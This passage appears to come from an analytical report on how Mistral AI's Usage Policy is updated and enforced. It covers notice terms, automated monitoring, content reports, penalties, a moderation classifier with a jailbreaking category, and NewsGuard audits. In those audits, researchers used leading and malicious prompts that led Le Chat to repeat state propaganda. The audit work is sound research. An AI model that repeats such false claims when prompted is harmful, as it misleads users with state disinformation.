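A bank might hire a security consultant to break into its network and report the weaknesses. If she asks a Mistral model to write code that exploits one of them, she is "exploiting vulnerabilities", even though the bank has agreed. ConductAtlas' *Security Violations and Circumvention Prohibition* notes that the policy has no exception for authorized security research. She could argue that a test with the owner's permission does not compromise anyone's security, and Mistral probably intended the policy to be read that way. Still, she would be safer with written permission from Mistral,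 or with a model she runs herself under a license that allows it.

Mistral has changed little else in the policy since then. On 6 May, it corrected a misspelled link to another document in the page header, according to ConductAtlas. On 11 June, along with the new wording on reports, Mistral introduced a reporting form and replaced "Le Chat" with "Vibe" in the list of products. The new name did not affect the scope, because the policy covers all products on Mistral's platform and the list only gives examples. In September, Mistral added navigation links and a choice of eight languages, but ConductAtlas found that these did not affect the rules. The version dated 11 June was still in place on 21 October, when ConductAtlas last captured the policy.

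### How much notice users get

Mistral does not promise in the policy to notify users of changes. ConductAtlas' *Mistral Right to Update Usage Policy* shows that, as of September 2026, Mistral reserved the right to update the document "from time to time on our website". In the November 2025 text, Mistral also advises users to check the page frequently.

The February 2025 Terms of Service were more generous about contract changes. Mistral AI promised at least 30 days' notice, by email or in the product, of changes that would have a significant negative effect on the user. All other changes took effect as soon as Mistral published them. It is unclear whether Mistral had to give notice of a stricter Usage Policy. It listed the policy among the documents it could update, but promised notice only for changes to the terms and any additional terms.

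The November 2025 terms for business customers have a similar gap. Mistral AI lists the Usage Policy among the documents it may update under a set procedure, but promises 30 days' notice only for material updates to the Additional Terms. A customer may object to "any update" that has a material adverse effect on it, and if it does so within 30 days, it keeps the old Additional Terms until its current order ends or 12 months pass, whichever comes first. But the old Additional Terms require compliance with the Usage Policy, presumably in its current form, so an objection might not protect the customer from a new prohibition.

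Mistral has since reduced customers' right to object to updates. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms* reports that, under the commercial terms of 25 September 2026, minor updates and updates for security or legal compliance can take effect immediately. A customer who disagrees with any other update can only stop using the service before the update takes effect.

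## How the policy is enforced and what outside tests show

A user who asks Le Chat to write an email that impersonates a bank and asks people for their passwords breaks the fraud clause. Mistral can act only if it finds out, and its contracts give it two ways to do so: automated monitoring and users' reports.

### Monitoring and zero data retention

In its consumer terms of 7 April 2026 for the European Economic Area (EEA), Mistral AI reserves the right to monitor use of its products automatically, partly to check that people follow the Usage Policy. The Additional Terms of November 2025 give it the same right over business customers on its own infrastructure. Mistral AI doesn't explain in either document what the software looks for or how much of the traffic it checks.

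It is also unclear how often a person reviews what the software finds. The EEA terms guarantee human review only "where required by law". Mistral AI goes further in its *Privacy Policy* (2025), stating that it does not use automated decision-making when it processes personal data. If so, a person should decide every suspension of a consumer's account. The policy doesn't cover business use.

How far back Mistral can review user activity depends on the product. It keeps Le Chat conversations until the user deletes them or closes the account. For most of its APIs, it keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days to monitor abuse.

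The zero data retention option removes those 30 days of storage. Mistral apparently doesn't check the traffic in real time either, since the terms quoted by Stanford CRFM exempt API customers with this option from abuse monitoring. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want that. The Usage Policy still binds these customers, but Mistral has given up its main way of noticing a breach. If the man with the bank email were a developer with zero data retention, Mistral would probably learn of the scam only from someone else and have no stored prompts to check the report against.

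### Reporting a violation

In November 2025, the policy listed two ways to report violations, through the Help Center or by writing to legal@mistral.ai. ConductAtlas recorded that Mistral replaced both with its web form in the June 2026 revision. Mistral had already mentioned the form in the EEA terms in April, and a 2 May copy of Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* explained how to fill it in.

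Mistral AI's *Report Content* page has a form where people choose a category, give the content's web address, describe the content and explain why it is illegal or breaks the rules. They also give their country, name and email address, though the name and email are optional for reports of child sexual abuse material. Mistral asks anyone reporting a private chat to share it first, which creates a link that opens the chat for anyone who has it. The company says its team will review the report promptly, but only that it "may" tell the person what it did.

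The form requires a web address, so it works best for people reporting their own chats or chats shared with them. The people who receive the fake bank email have no link to the conversation in which the man wrote it, and they probably don't know he used Le Chat.

Mistral's November 2025 terms require business customers and consumers outside the EU to promptly report any content they identify as violating the policy, including their own prompts and outputs. Taken literally, this means users must report themselves if they recognize that their own prompts break the policy, though Mistral presumably wanted to hear about bad answers from its models. In the EEA terms, Mistral says only that users "may" report content.

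Reporting content also gives Mistral rights over it. According to the help page, Mistral may access the reported prompts and outputs to improve its services, anywhere in the world and for as long as intellectual property rights last. Business customers grant a broader, perpetual and irrevocable right to access and use any of their content associated with the report. A company should probably check a chat for confidential material before reporting it.

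Mistral AI lists flagged and reported content as a separate exception to its promise not to train on users' data, and does not attach the consumer opt-out from model training to that exception. A chat that the monitoring software flags by mistake could therefore end up in training data even if the user has opted out.

### Penalties and appeals

For most breaches, Mistral AI says only that they "may result in" a penalty. It does not publish a scale of penalties or say whether a first offense normally leads to a warning, so a user who commits one of these breaches might lose their account or hear nothing.

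The CSAM rule leaves much less discretion, since Mistral "will" report even suspected material and "will" terminate the account. ConductAtlas found the same wording in a copy from September 2026 and reads it as giving the user no warning and no chance to put things right. This is severe for anyone wrongly suspected, who could lose the account and face a police report before explaining anything.

Few other penalties are as definite, though the Additional Terms set one for a much milder offense. A media company that uses Mistral's AFP news feature for editorial work without permission faces immediate suspension.

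How much notice consumers get depends on where they live. In the EEA, Mistral promises to warn users in advance where possible and let them fix the problem, unless the breach requires immediate termination or can't be fixed. Under the November 2025 terms for consumers outside the EU, Mistral may suspend or terminate an account immediately. In both cases, users may be unable to export their data after termination.

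Users who think Mistral has suspended them by mistake can write to support@mistral.ai. Mistral calls this an "appeal" in its terms for consumers outside the EU, but only gives the address in its terms for the EEA. It sets no deadline for its answer and does not promise that a different person will review the case. EEA consumers can also propose mediation, which is voluntary for both sides, through a center in Paris, or sue in their own country.

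### The moderation classifier

The best-documented part of Mistral's moderation is a classifier that scores text against categories of sensitive content. Le Chat was using it by November 2024. According to Mistral AI, this first version had nine categories, was trained in 11 languages, and could classify the last message of a conversation in the context of the earlier ones.

Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2* (2026) introduced a successor in March 2026 that can process much longer conversations. The new version has 11 categories. It splits "dangerous and criminal content" into two and adds a category for jailbreaking, meaning attempts to get around a model's safeguards, according to *Mistral Moderation 2411*, Mistral AI's page on the old version.

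The classifier gives each message a score between 0 and 1 for each category, and a score above a threshold counts as a violation. In an example from Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing*, a message about planning to take over the world scores 0.97 for dangerous and criminal content, and a remark about the lovely weather scores almost zero. Developers can set their own thresholds. They can also have Mistral block a prompt before it reaches the model, but this blocking doesn't check the model's answer.

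Mistral reports that, on an internal test set, its classifier's precision (the share of flagged messages that belong to the category) is between 0.8 and 1.0, and its recall (the share of messages in the category that it flags) is between 0.7 and 1.0. At the bottom of those ranges, one flag in five is wrong and the classifier misses three in ten of the messages it should flag.

Precision would probably be much lower in ordinary use, where most messages are harmless. If half the messages in the test set were violations and one category had both the lowest precision and the lowest recall, the classifier would wrongly flag 17.5% of harmless messages. Among 10,000 messages of which 100 were violations, it would catch 70 and wrongly flag about 1,730, so only about 4% of its flags would be right. Mistral doesn't publish the makeup of its test set, and the real figures may be far better than this,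 but the example shows why it would be unwise to suspend people based on the classifier alone.

The categories also don't line up neatly with the policy:

| Usage Policy clause | Nearest category | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal activities | Criminal, dangerous | No category for infringing others' rights |
| CSAM | Sexual | No separate category for material involving children |
| Non-consensual intimate images | Sexual | The classifier reads text and can't tell who consented |
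| Hate and discrimination | Hate and discrimination | Genocide denial is not mentioned |
| Violence and threats | Violence and threats | The category includes mere descriptions of violence |
| Self-harm | Self-harm | The category adds eating disorders and statements of intent |
| Fraud and scams | Criminal | No separate category |
| Misinformation | None | |
| Privacy | Personal identifying information | Other intrusions on privacy are missing |
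| Professional advice | Health, financial, law | The classifier can't tell who is qualified |
| Security (added in 2026) | Jailbreaking, criminal | No separate category for malware |

Misinformation is the only clause with no real match, which is understandable because software can't detect a false claim from its subject alone. Fraud, intellectual property and genocide denial have at best a partial match.

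The classifier also flags things that the policy allows. Explicit fiction about invented adults would score highly as sexual content, though no clause in the policy bans it. The nurse who asks how to treat a leg ulcer would probably be flagged under the health category, which covers any attempt to get detailed medical advice, though the most likely reading of the professional advice clause allows her question. So a high score is at most a reason to look more closely. Mistral does not say what score, if any, leads it to review an account.

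Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) announced a more flexible classifier in August. Shieldstral is a small open-weight model that answers yes-or-no questions about text and images, such as whether something promotes physical violence. A developer could use it to check for genocide denial or phishing without retraining the model. The announcement does not mention using Shieldstral to moderate Vibe.

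### Tests of Le Chat on false claims

Outside researchers have mostly tested Mistral's models on misinformation, the clause that the classifier doesn't cover. In April 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, prompted Le Chat with false claims about the war in Iran that Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-aligned sources had spread (Blachez, 2026). Le Chat repeated them 50% of the time in English and 56.6% of the time in French.

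The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation* reports that NewsGuard tested Le Chat on ten claims, including an invented typhus outbreak on the French aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle. NewsGuard presented each claim as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a malicious request to repackage it. Le Chat repeated the claim in 60% of its responses to leading questions.

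NewsGuard tested ten claims with three kinds of prompt in each language, so its results correspond to 15 false answers out of 30 in English and 17 out of 30 in French. A difference of two answers is too small to show that Le Chat is worse in French. The overall error rate is clearly bad, but NewsGuard chose these claims because propagandists were spreading them, and Le Chat presumably makes far fewer errors on everyday questions.

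The audit is also only indirect evidence about the Usage Policy, which governs users. If someone asks in good faith whether there was typhus on the Charles de Gaulle and Le Chat says yes, the model has failed, but the user has broken no rule. Only the malicious requests clearly fall under the misinformation clause, and there the person in breach would be NewsGuard's tester. The rate of false answers doesn't measure whether Mistral then enforced the policy against the account, since a company can suspend users whether or not its model refuses their requests.

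A direct test would mean deliberately breaking the rules and recording what happened to the accounts. Mistral's consumer terms make this awkward because they forbid bypassing moderation, testing the products for vulnerabilities and opening several accounts. The NewsGuard result does suggest that Le Chat had no effective automatic block on this kind of content in April 2026.

In June, Euronews (2026) reported on a separate study in which researchers scored answers from 1, for amplifying misleading or false claims, to 5, for a balanced response. All four Mistral versions tested scored below 40% on detecting Kremlin talking points, and at least 12 answers referred to sanctioned sources such as Russia Today or Sputnik. These results support NewsGuard's finding that Mistral's models have a problem with state propaganda, but they measure the models in the same indirect way.

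In July, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots, including Mistral's, on ten pro-China claims. Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* that, on average, the chatbots answered typical user prompts falsely 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. The problem is therefore not unique to Mistral. The averages don't show whether Mistral's chatbot did better or worse than its rivals, and they aren't comparable with the April figures, which included malicious requests.

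### The missing enforcement figures

Stanford CRFM found no figures from Mistral on reports, suspensions or appeals for its 2025 transparency index, though such figures would be much better evidence of enforcement. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Mistral's total fell from 55 to 18, according to Stanford University (2025), while the average fell from 58 to 40. Stanford had changed the criteria, which explains some of the drop. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies submitted their own reports, while the index team had to prepare Mistral's.

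Stanford CRFM gave Mistral one point for disclosing which uses it prohibits and another for describing how it enforces its policy. It gave no points for enforcement statistics or for Mistral's process for handling misuse incidents, because it could not tell whether or when Mistral would disclose the results.

The points measure disclosure, and Mistral earned three more because its terms prohibit vulnerability testing. The index team took the ban as a clear statement that Mistral had no bug bounty, no process for outsiders to disclose flaws and no legal protection for good-faith researchers. A reader who saw only the score might wrongly think that Mistral welcomed outside testing.

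The EU's Digital Services Act should eventually produce some of the missing numbers. Mistral AI's *How does Mistral comply with the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA)?* names contact points for authorities and users, links to the reporting form and states that the company has fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU, the threshold for the law's strictest duties. It also says that the company publishes an annual transparency report, but in June 2026 the entry for the 2025 report still read "Publication coming soon". The report may have appeared since.

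OpenAI explains in the cover letter to its 2025 report that the DSA requires companies to describe how they acted on government orders, users' notices and complaints, and how they used automated tools and human moderators. Anthropic has also published a report, covering May to December 2025. Mistral should have at least some of the data it needs for such a report, because it states on its reporting form page that it compiles anonymous statistics on the reports it receives.
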